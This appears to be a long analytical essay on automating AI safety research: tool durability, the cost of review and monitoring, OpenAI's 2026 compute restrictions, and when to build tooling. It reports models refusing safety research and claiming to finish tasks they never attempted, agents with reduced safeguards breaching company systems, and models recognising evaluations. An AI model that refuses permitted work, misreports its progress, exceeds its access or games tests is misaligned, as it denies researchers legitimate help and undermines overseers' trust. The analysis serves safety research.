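### How long tools stay useful

A team that expects better models soon will want to build only tools that will still be useful with those models. Scaffolding seems the least likely to last, because it often makes up for a weakness that the next model won't have. Data, evaluations and environments seem safer, since any model can use them, though the evidence only partly supports this distinction.

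The fixed workflow that Wen and colleagues gave their agents made the results worse, and general context files mostly add cost. The best tools in AuditBench were also scaffolding, but they helped because agents didn't use the simpler versions persistently enough, so a more persistent agent may no longer need them. Petri's scaffolding has a better chance of lasting because its division of work between an auditor, a target and a judge still applies when researchers replace any of the three models. Even so, Petri needed major changes to its architecture within seven months of its release.

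Evaluations can become outdated just as quickly. In January 2026, less than four months after Petri's release, Anthropic had to revise the tool's existing seed instructions because models were recognising too many of the tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that vague instructions had led the auditor to invent implausible details. The team added realistic names and background, and made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. It also built a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic.

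The revised instructions alone reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases in which a model mentioned the test. The changes also made some models miss the opportunities to misbehave, so the test couldn't show what they would have done. Anthropic added 70 scenarios at the same time, for a total of 181.

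A test can become less reliable even during the training of a single model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. The same scenarios would therefore have given less trustworthy results by the end.

Researchers have since found a more general way to make Petri's tests realistic. The auditor drafts a message, the target model criticises its realism, and the auditor tries again. To measure the effect, the researchers showed a model a test alongside a real conversation and asked which was real. If the tests were perfectly realistic, the model would choose wrongly half the time. The new method roughly tripled the rate of wrong choices for three of the four models tested, though it remained below half. A method like this should stay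 useful longer than any single scenario, because people can apply it to new scenarios and models. But it uses far more computing power, and it would fail if a target model deliberately gave bad advice.

Benchmarks also become too easy, and Chen and colleagues warn that people have to select them again for more capable models. Published scenarios can also end up in later models' training data, so Anthropic shares only part of what it uses in its internal audits. A reader of Hobbhahn's post suggested giving each test numbered versions and a public record of every change, as with published software, and keeping a private set of questions. Researchers could then avoid comparing scores from different versions and notice when a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones.

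Data with known answers may stay useful longer than tests of ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of people to discover it. The challenge was still useful when Anthropic later tested an AI investigator agent on it, because the answer hadn't changed. The models in AuditBench could stay useful for as long, though they may resemble new models less and less.

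AuditBench's investigators found planted behaviours much more easily when researchers had trained the model on invented documents than on example conversations. A tool that does well on behaviours planted one way might do badly on those planted the other way, and even worse on behaviours that nobody planted.

This evidence suggests a rough order, although the time spans are guesses from less than two years of experience:

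| Likely useful life | Tooling | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Fixed workflows, general context files, workarounds for a model's mistakes | A model that no longer needs the help |
| Months, or longer with regular upkeep | Package guides, test scenarios, benchmarks, auditing prompts | New software versions, or models that master or recognise the tests |
| Possibly years | Records of past experiments, models with known hidden behaviours, protected scoring systems, software that works with any model | A change in the questions that researchers need to answer |

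It is harder to predict how long a written proposal will stay useful. A proposal to repeat an experiment with 20 small variations may be obsolete once an agent can think of the variations itself, but a careful account of what evidence would settle an important question could remain useful for years.

Researchers could measure a tool's durability directly by running an old and a new model with and without it. Suppose a package guide raises the old model's success rate from 40% to 60%, but the new model succeeds 75% of the time with or without it. The guide was useful for the old model but adds nothing to the new one. Neither the AuditBench experiments nor the tests of Chen and colleagues' set-up made this comparison across generations. A safety team could make it with little effort whenever a new model arrives, and delete the instructions that no longer help.

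## What safety precautions cost automated research

A team with its tools ready on the day a new model arrives still has a safety overhead, because it has to use the model safely and check its work.

The most obvious overhead is the time people spend reviewing what agents produce. Automated approval, in which one model reads another's code before the code may run, uses computing power and makes agents wait. Isolated computing requires engineers to build environments that lack free access to the internet and other company systems, and agents lose some of their tools. If a company limits who may use its strongest model, everyone else has to use a weaker one. During a pause, some research stops completely.

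Paperwork may soon add to the overhead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

### Why safety research may pay more

Safety researchers often need a model that misbehaves, which capabilities researchers rarely do. To test whether an audit can expose a hidden objective, they first have to train a model to have one. To measure how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, they may have to switch off some of its safeguards. Both kinds of model need stricter isolation than an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test compromised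 parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Safety researchers also need access to the newest models, which tend to have the tightest restrictions. Groups outside the companies get the least access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

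Models that refuse to do safety research add to the overhead. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 refused safety research much more often than general AI research, such as improving a model's mathematics. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom refused either kind. When Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they often reported finishing tasks they had not attempted.

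The same thing happened in the team's own work, where Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat some text for the study because the research involved deception. On another project, a researcher had to write answers to likely objections before Sonnet 4.5 would help, and an early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. Later models have mostly stopped refusing such work. UK AISI found almost no refusals of safety research by Claude Mythos Preview.

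Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, closed commercial models failed to help Hugging Face respond to the July attack, so it used GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The writer's team later had a similar problem when Claude Fable 5 flagged a request for a security scan.

Nobody has measured whether precautions add more overhead, on average, to safety research than to other AI research. Much safety research, such as the half-hour training runs on small models in Chen and colleagues' August experiments, needs few precautions. A company can also put safety research first in the queue, as OpenAI did in August when it began moving work into more secure environments.

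### How checking limits the gain

Suppose a study would take people 100 hours. Agents that work ten times as fast finish it in 10 hours, and a researcher then spends 30 hours checking it. The study takes 40 hours in all, a speedup of 2.5. If agents are s times as fast as people, and checking takes a share r of the original human time, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1/s + r)

| Speed of the agents | Checking takes 10% of the original time | Checking takes 30% | Checking takes 50% |
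|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times human speed | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Limit for any speed | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If checking takes a fraction r of the original time, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however fast the agents become. When r is 30%, making the agents ten times faster again raises the speedup only from 2.5 to 3.2. Halving the checking time instead would raise it to 4.

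The formula assumes that people and agents take turns. If agents start the next study while a person checks the last one, the slower step determines the overall speed. In the example, the speedup would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, but no further. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery with AI, reaches the same conclusion more generally. When checking a result takes far more resources than producing it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many results can be checked.

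Review also changes how much other precautions slow research. Suppose a company bars a safety team from its strongest model, which works ten times as fast as people, and the next best works five times as fast. Without any checking, the team would lose half its speed. If checking takes 30% of the time people would have needed for the whole job, the overall speedup falls only from 2.5 to 2. A team with a long review queue can therefore give up the strongest model with a fairly small loss of speed, provided the weaker one doesn't make more mistakes.

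#### How long checking takes

There are no good measurements of r for safety research. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median self-reported speedup was three times. If respondents included checking time in that answer, checking took at most a third of the time the work would have taken without AI. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The 2026 respondents also put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

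Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. OpenAI found that people stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed. Neither finding measures how much time people spent, and a single intervention might take a minute or an afternoon.

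According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), checking time also depends on how new the result is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what would happen if the result were wrong. A chart for an internal meeting may need only a glance, while an argument that a model is safe to release may take longer to check than it would have taken to write.

People who do research themselves work out the reasoning as they go, but someone checking an agent's work has to reconstruct that reasoning, decide what the agent should have done, and then judge whether each difference is harmless or a mistake. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the effort of checking grows with the depth of the reasoning as well as the length of the work, because a checker who skips a step can miss an error that affects everything after it. If so, r will rise as agents move from short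 coding tasks to whole studies, unless checking methods improve.

### Making checks cheaper

A trustworthy score can save people from reading most of the agents' work. In the August experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents produced 1,601 training methods. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken a researcher about 800 hours and cost about $120,000, at the $150 an hour the team paid its human participants. Each half hour of review costs as much as almost 19 hours of an agent's time.

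Automated monitors did the first round of checking. They screened the code for rule-breaking and compared it with the agent's written description. They rejected the method if the two differed in substance, or if the description left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. The evaluator then ranked the approved methods, so people could concentrate on the best. This works much less well for research without a score, where someone has to read a study to learn whether it is any good.

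The written descriptions are also a sensible use of cheap agent time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, while every later reader must work through it again. Suppose agents spend extra time making their work easy to follow, which slows them from ten times human speed to eight but cuts checking from 30% of the original time to 20%. The overall speedup rises from 2.5 to 3.1, and anyone who checks the work later saves time too.

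AI can do some of the checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes automated systems that build new results on earlier ones, so a weak checker can let false results accumulate and ruin a whole run. It recommends giving the checker more computing power and designing it to reject as many wrong results as possible while wrongly rejecting only a small, fixed share of correct ones.

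If 80 of 100 results are sound, a checker that rejects 90% of wrong results and 5% of sound ones will pass 76 sound results and 2 wrong ones, so fewer than 3% of the results it approves are wrong. If only 20 of the 100 are sound, the same checker passes 19 sound results and 8 wrong ones, so about 30% of those it approves are wrong. An automated checker's approval is therefore least reliable when agents make the most mistakes, and in research without clear answers the checker may miss the same mistakes the agents do.

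#### The computing cost of monitoring

Companies also monitor agents for dangerous behaviour while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, though the figure varies considerably between types of work.

With a fixed budget, a 20% surcharge leaves about 17% less computing power for research. If progress grows with the square root of computing power for experiments, as Cotra assumes, research would slow by about 9%. This estimate is probably too high for a whole company, since the surcharge applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. Even 9% is small compared with the effect of human review in the table.

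Monitoring takes people's time as well. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's staff have to pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The time lost to this rule depends on how many false alarms there are and how hard they are to rule out.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's response to the July incident is the best-measured case of safety overhead so far. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which provides separate environments where models can run code. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

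OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It continued some experiments on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for these experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might be capable of cyberattacks that OpenAI's risk framework classes as critical. A second restriction then limited Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

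These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Almost none of the processors stood idle, because researchers found other uses for them.

Probably more than 2% of the research was lost, because an hour of computing on an older model may be worth less than an hour on Astra. If it was worth half as much, the value of the work fell by about 14%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and one week in which teams were still adapting is weak evidence of the lasting effect. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company described the overall cost and delay to its frontier research as "great".

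The two restrictions had different effects because researchers could find substitutes more easily in August. The July shutdown affected a service that many experiments needed, so switching models didn't help. The August restriction applied to only one class of model, and researchers could switch to another.

Substituting an older model works badly for some safety research. An engineer testing a new training method can often use an older model, but a researcher who wants to know whether Astra deceives its users has to test Astra. A restriction that barely affects a company's total research could therefore stop the safety studies that matter most. Moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first was a good way for OpenAI to limit this problem.

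Substitution also weakens restrictions meant to slow capabilities research, including the waiting period Amodei proposed for new models, because a company can run more experiments on its older models while it waits. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how companies could best use the computing power that restrictions free up. Safety research is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI didn't say how much of the freed computing power went to safety research in August.

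### Whether the overhead is worth paying

If agents will be both useful and reasonably safe for only a year or two, every month spent on precautions uses up a significant part of that time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it proposes building more powerful AI to defend against the dangers of powerful AI. But Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

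Companies have judged the need for precautions differently. When OpenAI announced its changes in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic has since postponed pre-training its next model to give safety work more time.

The opposing argument is that unchecked research has little value. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that an agent's code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, so an experiment may not have tested what its author thinks it did. Mistakes can also spread to work that builds on them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that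 depended on it.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong mathematical proof, for example, does little harm if someone finds the mistake the next day. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people, and eight in ten of their studies are sound. In the time people would take to do one study, a team that checks nothing gets eight sound studies and two wrong ones. If the team also spends 30% of that time checking each study, it completes two and a half studies and keeps the two that are sound.

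The first team has six more sound studies, but also two wrong ones that it can't identify. It does better overall unless a wrong study does more than three times as much harm as a sound one does good. An idea for a training method will usually pass that test, because someone will try it again before relying on it and a bad idea only wastes an experiment. But a study that wrongly concludes that a model isn't scheming could do enormous harm. Teams can reasonably skip most checks on early ideas, but they should check anything that feeds into a decision to release a model, even if this uses up most of the time agents saved.

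The example assumes that checkers catch every mistake. Checking is worth less if they miss some, as people are likely to do on tasks that are hard to supervise. But unchecked work would still contain the mistakes, so this isn't a reason to rely on it.

Precautions can also save time. A measure that slows research by 5% delays it by about two and a half weeks over a year, not much more than the two weeks for which OpenAI stopped part of its training. If the measure prevented one such stoppage a year, it could save nearly as much time as it took, even without counting the harm to others. The July incident can't show which precautions would have been enough.

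Overhead is most worrying when it slows safety research more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often rely on scores, so their work may need less human checking. If checking takes 10% of the original time in capabilities research and 30% in safety research, agents ten times as fast as people speed up capabilities research by a factor of 5 and safety research by a factor of 2.5. With agents 100 times as fast, the factors are 9.1 and 3.2. Faster agents would thus widen the gap, while more reviewers or better checking methods for safety research would narrow it.

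## Whether to build tooling now or wait

The SPAR researchers, who wrote package guides and ready-made environments for agents, want people to build tools now. In support, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a year of safety research at threefold speed and another at tenfold speed would add about six effective years, after delays, overhead and other difficulties halve the benefit. The estimate comes from *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025) and applies to a scenario where AI overtakes top experts at nearly all mental work within four years.

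The first year adds two effective years to the one that people would do anyway, and the second adds nine, for a total of 11. Half of that is 5.5, which rounds to six.

Greenblatt called the inputs quite optimistic and drew a gloomier conclusion than the SPAR researchers. He argued that companies probably won't be able to show that such AI is safe, even with six extra years of research. About five of those six years come from the year with the faster AI, and a company can count on them only if it has good reason to think that this AI won't sabotage its safety work. Greenblatt thought that showing this might be even harder than showing it for the more capable AI that follows, because people would have much less help.

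The table shows what happens to the estimate when one input changes.

| Change | Calculation | Additional effective years |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2 + 9) × 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Losses take a quarter of the benefit | (2 + 9) × 3/4 | 8.3 |
| Losses take three quarters | (2 + 9) × 1/4 | 2.8 |
| The slower phase lasts two years | (4 + 9) × 1/2 | 6.5 |
| The faster phase lasts three months | (2 + 2.25) × 1/2 | 2.1 |
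| The faster AI is too dangerous to use, so the team keeps the slower one | (2 + 2) × 1/2 | 2 |
| Research grows with the square root of researchers' speed | (0.7 + 2.2) × 1/2 | 1.4 |

An extra year with the slower AI adds only one effective year, while losing most of the time with the faster AI removes more than three.

The last row matters because Greenblatt's speeds describe labour rather than overall progress. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he defines a "10x AI" as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work ten times as fast. Limited computing power would still hold the company back, so he guessed that such an AI would make overall AI progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Safety research usually needs less computing power, so the right figure for it is probably between 1.4 and 5.5.

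Greenblatt's definition also gives an organisation about six months to learn to use the AI. Suppose a team gets no benefit from the first model for six months, then continues at that model's threefold speed for six months after the second arrives. The first year then adds one effective year instead of two, and the second adds five and a half instead of nine. The delays alone would remove four and a half effective years, most of the loss that Greenblatt allowed for all causes. If tools cut each delay to two months, the team would lose only one and a half.

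Those three effective years are about the best case for building tools early. They depend on a tenfold speedup and long delays, and nobody has measured either in safety research. The benefit also depends on the research being correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to contain mistakes that people can't spot, and a year of such research could leave a laboratory worse informed.

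### Postponing a research project

Postponing a research project and postponing tooling are separate decisions. A team might leave a large interpretability study until better agents can run it, and build the tests those agents will need in the meantime.

Astronomers worked out the arithmetic of postponing a project in 1999, half as a joke. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a very long calculation to run might then finish sooner by going to the beach for a while and buying a faster computer afterwards. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine, and speed doubles every D months, a person who waits s months finishes after:

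finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The best wait is:

s = c × ln(N ÷ c), where c = D ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × D

When N is smaller than c, the formula gives a negative wait, so the person should start at once. With an 18-month doubling time, c is 26 months. A calculation that would take 41 months if started now is worth postponing for a year, because it would then finish about three months earlier.

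Suppose, for illustration, that research tools double in speed every six months, which makes c about 8.7 months. If a project would take 24 months with today's tools and the team has to use the same tools throughout, it should wait almost nine months before starting, and will finish 17.5 months from now. The first month of waiting shortens the work by about 2.6 months. It would shorten a five-month project by only about half a month, so a team with that project should start immediately.

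| Length at today's speed | Best start with fixed tools | Finish with fixed tools | Finish if the team starts at once and keeps upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Now | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 12 months | After 2.8 months | 11.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 24 months | After 8.8 months | 17.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 60 months | After 16.8 months | 25.4 months | 17.9 months |

The last column is closer to how people use agents. An astronomer in 1999 may have had to finish a simulation on the machine that started it, but a team can usually give a half-finished project to a new model. If it can, starting immediately always brings the result soonest. The assumption of fixed tools better fits a study that has to use one model throughout, such as an experiment whose results wouldn't be comparable if the model changed halfway.

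Waiting also relies on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), which gives a later account of the same calculation, points out that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If the team waits almost nine months to start its 24-month project and the tools don't improve, it finishes after nearly 33 months instead of 24.

#### What else the team could do

Postponing a project makes more sense when the team has other useful work. If a team starts the 24-month project at once and keeps upgrading, it finishes after 11.5 months, which leaves six of the first 17.5 months for other work. If it does other work for the first 8.8 months, the project then takes only six months. The team has 11.5 months for other work over the same period, but the project finishes more than three months later.

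Whether the extra five and a half months are worth the later result depends on who needs the result. Hobbhahn wants people to use the earliest AI that can help with each task, because the next model will be less safe if its developers missed safety advances they could have had (*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*). For example, if a method for detecting sabotage is finished three months late, it may be too late to use on the model it was meant for.

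The gain also assumes that better tools don't speed up the other work. If they speed up everything equally, the team gets the same amount done in either order. To get the most done, a team should therefore start with the work that AI will speed up least, regardless of its size.

The SPAR researchers give an example that seems to depend on project size. They think it's often better to complete ten small projects in six months and then a large one in two than to spend seven months on the large one alone. But a team that starts with the large project can do the small ones afterwards, with better tools. The example assumes that the large project goes from seven months to two, a speedup of 3.5. If the small projects speed up as much, they take about 1.7 months, and the team finishes all eleven projects in 8.7 months instead of eight.

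The order matters much more if the small projects depend on human judgement and AI hardly helps with them. Doing the large one first would then take 13 months in all. The SPAR researchers also make an exception for big projects that are hard to automate and that later work depends on, such as ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of test environments for AI control.

#### A researcher's own subject

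The same reasoning can make researchers doubt whether to work on their own subject now. For example, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for signs inside a model that it reached an answer in an unusual way. Agents may soon be able to run the experiments that make up much of this work, and laboratories may be able to use the first highly capable agents safely without this technique. If both are true, researchers in the field should probably leave most of these experiments for later.

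It would be better to do two kinds of work first. One is developing simpler methods for using those first agents safely, such as testing whether a monitoring system would stop a model that tried to do harm. The other is work that AI won't speed up soon but that later systems will need. The best projects of this kind make further research easier to automate. For example, agents might struggle to decide what makes a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people have defined this precisely, agents can search for explanations that fit the definition.

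There are good reasons not to take this too far. The right definition is hard to find without testing candidates on real models, so the conceptual work needs some experiments now. Forecasts of which research AI will speed up first are also unreliable. In 2025, an interpretability researcher first thought that six to twelve months of better tooling could make their own project three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even with no better models, but two months later cut the figure to between one and a half and two (*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*).

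The project's aim hadn't changed. In the first estimate, most of the time went into training toy models with many settings, looking at the results and trying again, and a fleet of agents could have done several rounds without help. Then the team moved to real models. Each run took more than three hours instead of less than one, the measurements were less clear, and people had to think much harder about which variants were worth trying. If someone's forecast for their own project can change this much in two months, they should move some, but not all, of their effort towards work that is hard to automate.

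Doing research by hand may also make a person better at directing agents later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI research might combine. Suppose agents will do ten units of research. If human research simply adds to theirs, a person who goes from one unit to two raises the total from 11 to 12. If people's understanding multiplies what agents achieve, doubling it raises the total from 10 to 20. Under the additive model, there is little reason to do work today that agents could do later. People who stop doing research under the multiplicative model lose the knowledge they will need to supervise agents.

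Agents' recent work suggests that how much deep human knowledge helps depends on whether the problem has a score. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, agents succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail, so deeper human knowledge might not have helped much. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, the people who saw what was wrong with the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. A team that plans to automate unscored research therefore has good reason to keep doing some of it by hand.

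One reader of the additive and multiplicative comparison doubted that being a good supervisor would matter for long. They would rather work on methods for checking AI, because better checks let people use more powerful models on every research problem at the same risk. The original writer replied that nobody can measure that risk, so nobody would know whether a new method had kept it the same. The reader answered that a safety team can at least say whether two plans worry it equally. This test is weak, but laboratories already have to make such comparisons whenever they decide how to use a model.

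### When a tool repays the time spent on it

A tool that shortens an integration delay lets a team work at its faster speed sooner. The gain, in months of unaided work, is roughly:

gain = months of delay removed × (speedup − 1) × chance that the tool is still useful

The tool is worth building if the gain, in months of work, is larger than the months the team spends building it. The speedup has to account for the time people spend checking the agents' work, which can limit the speedup to a factor of two or three however fast the agents are. The numbers in the following cases are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a safety team.

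Suppose a team can spend six weeks building tests that agents can't tamper with. There is a 60% chance that the tests will still suit the next model, and if they do, they will remove two months of delay in using it. The model makes the team three times as fast, so each month of delay removed adds two extra months' worth of work. The expected gain is 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 months of work for one and a half months spent, so the team should build the tests.

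Now suppose the team spends a month on a fixed workflow that tells agents how to run an experiment. It would remove two weeks of delay but has only a 30% chance of helping the next model. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 months, so the team would do better to spend the month on research.

A different speedup can reverse either answer. If the model made the team only one and a half times as fast, the tests would gain 0.6 months, less than the six weeks spent on them. If it made the team ten times as fast, even the workflow would gain 1.35 months, more than the month it took. Preparation therefore looks most attractive for the most capable models, but people also know least about what those models will need, so a tool built now is less likely to suit them.

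Some tools make a team faster for as long as it uses them, instead of shortening a delay. The time needed to recover the months spent building such a tool is that number of months divided by (speedup − 1). If the interpretability researcher's team spent nine months on tooling, it would recover the time in three months at the researcher's higher estimate, a fourfold speedup. At the lower estimate, 1.75 times, it would need a year, and by then new models might have replaced much of what the team built. Both recovery times are optimistic, because the estimates compare the team with its own speed a year earlier, and AI had already made it faster since then.

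A commenter on that post agreed that researchers waste an enormous amount of time on simple chores, but did not agree that it is easy to hand those chores to agents. They had made their own experiments fast with ordinary software, and would have improved it further with more time. For any team, a better script or search method might remove the same delay as an agent would, at a lower cost and with no agent output to check.

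#### Tools that many teams use

The calculation changes a great deal when many teams use a tool. If a team spends two months on an auditing tool that removes only two weeks of delay for itself, it gains 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 months, which is less than it spent. If nine other teams gain the same amount, the total gain is six months. A single team has little reason to build such a tool, so it may never get built unless a funder or a larger organisation pays for it.

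A tool only helps teams that adopt it, and each team has to learn it and check that it works with their agents. If that takes a week per team, ten teams together spend more than two months, and the total gain falls from six months to less than four. Good documentation for people can therefore save more time than another feature.

### Which early work keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much the value of an hour of this work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Distant problems are harder to see clearly, so people who start early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution. They may also do by hand what later tools would have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would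 have later.

Ord gives four reasons for doing some things early. People should correct a wrong course as soon as possible, because every year on it is wasted. They should acquire lasting skills early, when there is more time left to use them. They should also start early on anything that increases the labour available later, such as raising money or attracting researchers. He is less sure of the fourth reason, which he calls serial depth. Some work has to be done in stages, like building a skyscraper floor by floor, so adding workers at the end can't make up for a late start.

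Ord counts improvements as investments in lasting skill only if they persist and need little upkeep. Many tools for agents don't meet this standard, though records of failed experiments and models with known hidden behaviours come closer.

Ord was writing when surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Several forecasters now expect AI that can take over AI research in 2027 or soon after. This weakens the reason to wait, because a team preparing for next year's models can guess what will be needed much better than someone in 2014 could. A short horizon also weakens the case for investments that grow slowly. A programme that takes two years to turn students into safety researchers would produce its first researchers in late 2028, after the date in some of these forecasts.

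Serial depth may matter more, however. To test whether a model hides its aims, people have to agree on what counts as hiding, build the test, see how existing models respond, and then fix the faults this reveals. A team with thousands of agents in the last month before a release still couldn't do these steps all at once.

Some people expect most of the important safety work to fall in a short "crunch time", when laboratories first have models that are both dangerous and very useful. A month of research saved then could be worth much more than a month now, when research has to rely on weaker models as stand-ins. If it is worth three times as much, even the auditing tool that saved a single team 0.6 months would be worth almost two months of present work. But the higher stakes also make it more dangerous to prepare with bad stand-ins. A team that trusts a test because it worked on weak models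 may enter crunch time with a false belief, and would have been better off with no test.

### Objections to building now

#### Better models will build the tools

The simplest objection to building tools now is that agents already do engineering very well and will soon be able to build their own. Suppose a new model speeds up tool-building as much as it speeds up research. With a threefold speedup, a tool that would take people three months to build takes one month. If people continue their research unaided during that month, they lose one month × (3 − 1) = 2 months of research by waiting. They would have lost three months of research by building the tool in advance.

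This holds for any speedup. If the tool takes b months to build by hand and the model works s times as fast, waiting loses b × (1 − 1/s) months of research, which is always less than b. A bigger speedup means that each month of delay loses more research, but it also shortens the delay because the model builds the tool faster. On these assumptions, a team working only for itself should build a tool in advance only if research will be more valuable later than it is now.

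The objection fails for tools that AI can't speed up as much as the research itself. Suppose a new benchmark takes two months: two weeks of coding, and six weeks in which people read examples and decide what should count as a failure. A model that works three times as fast cuts the coding to about five days, so the benchmark still takes about 1.7 months. If research can't go three times as fast until the benchmark exists, each of those months loses two extra months of research, or about 1.7 × 2 = 3.3 months in total. Even with only a 70% chance that the benchmark will still be useful, building it now gains an expected 2.3 months of research for two months of work. With a tenfold speedup, the expected gain would be almost ten months.

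People should prepare the parts of the work that depend on their own judgement, on other organisations or on the passage of time, such as agreeing on measurements, getting permission to use computing power and recording what went wrong in past experiments. They can leave most code, package guides and ordinary documentation for the next model to write.

#### Laboratories will do it anyway

AI companies have more money, more computing power and earlier access to models than anyone else, and Anthropic was already working on automated safety research when Hobbhahn's post appeared in April 2025. One commenter on the post suggested that people who want to work on automation might do better to join a company's safety team first.

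Another reader, who was raising money for an independent organisation, replied that nobody uses this argument against outside groups that study interpretability or test models. An outside organisation could also help many small groups automate their own ideas, which companies have less reason to do. This reader also thought that setting up infrastructure for current models could take more than two years, and that with good enough scaffolding, current models might match the next generation's results.

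The last two claims now look wrong. Less than 17 months later, Chen and colleagues published results from a working system for automated research on small models. Because scaffolding goes out of date quickly, a large project started in 2025 would probably have spent much of its time on problems that newer models no longer have.

The case for building tools outside AI companies is stronger where the companies have the wrong incentives. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* predicts that competition will keep even responsible companies from spending more than a small or moderate share of their resources on safety. Companies will build what they need for their own models, but they have less reason to build tests that could embarrass them or tools that compare them with rivals. Anthropic handed Petri to a non-profit in response to a similar problem.

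An outside team can account for this objection in the break-even calculation by multiplying the gain by the chance that nobody else will publish an equally good tool in time. If the team that planned six weeks of work on tests thinks there is a 70% chance that a company will release similar ones, it multiplies by 0.3, and the gain falls from 2.4 months to about 0.7. The team should then do something else or ask the company what it is building.

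#### The tools will also speed up capabilities

A tool that helps agents run safety experiments may help them run other experiments too, including ones that advance capabilities. One person who replied to Hobbhahn had kept a start-up proposal private for this reason. The worry is more serious if capabilities research speeds up first, as *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts.

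The SPAR researchers answer that their own tools mostly remove a disadvantage for safety research, since agents already know the packages that capabilities researchers use. This is a good answer for specialised tools, but it doesn't apply to general software for managing hundreds of agents, which a capabilities team could use just as well.

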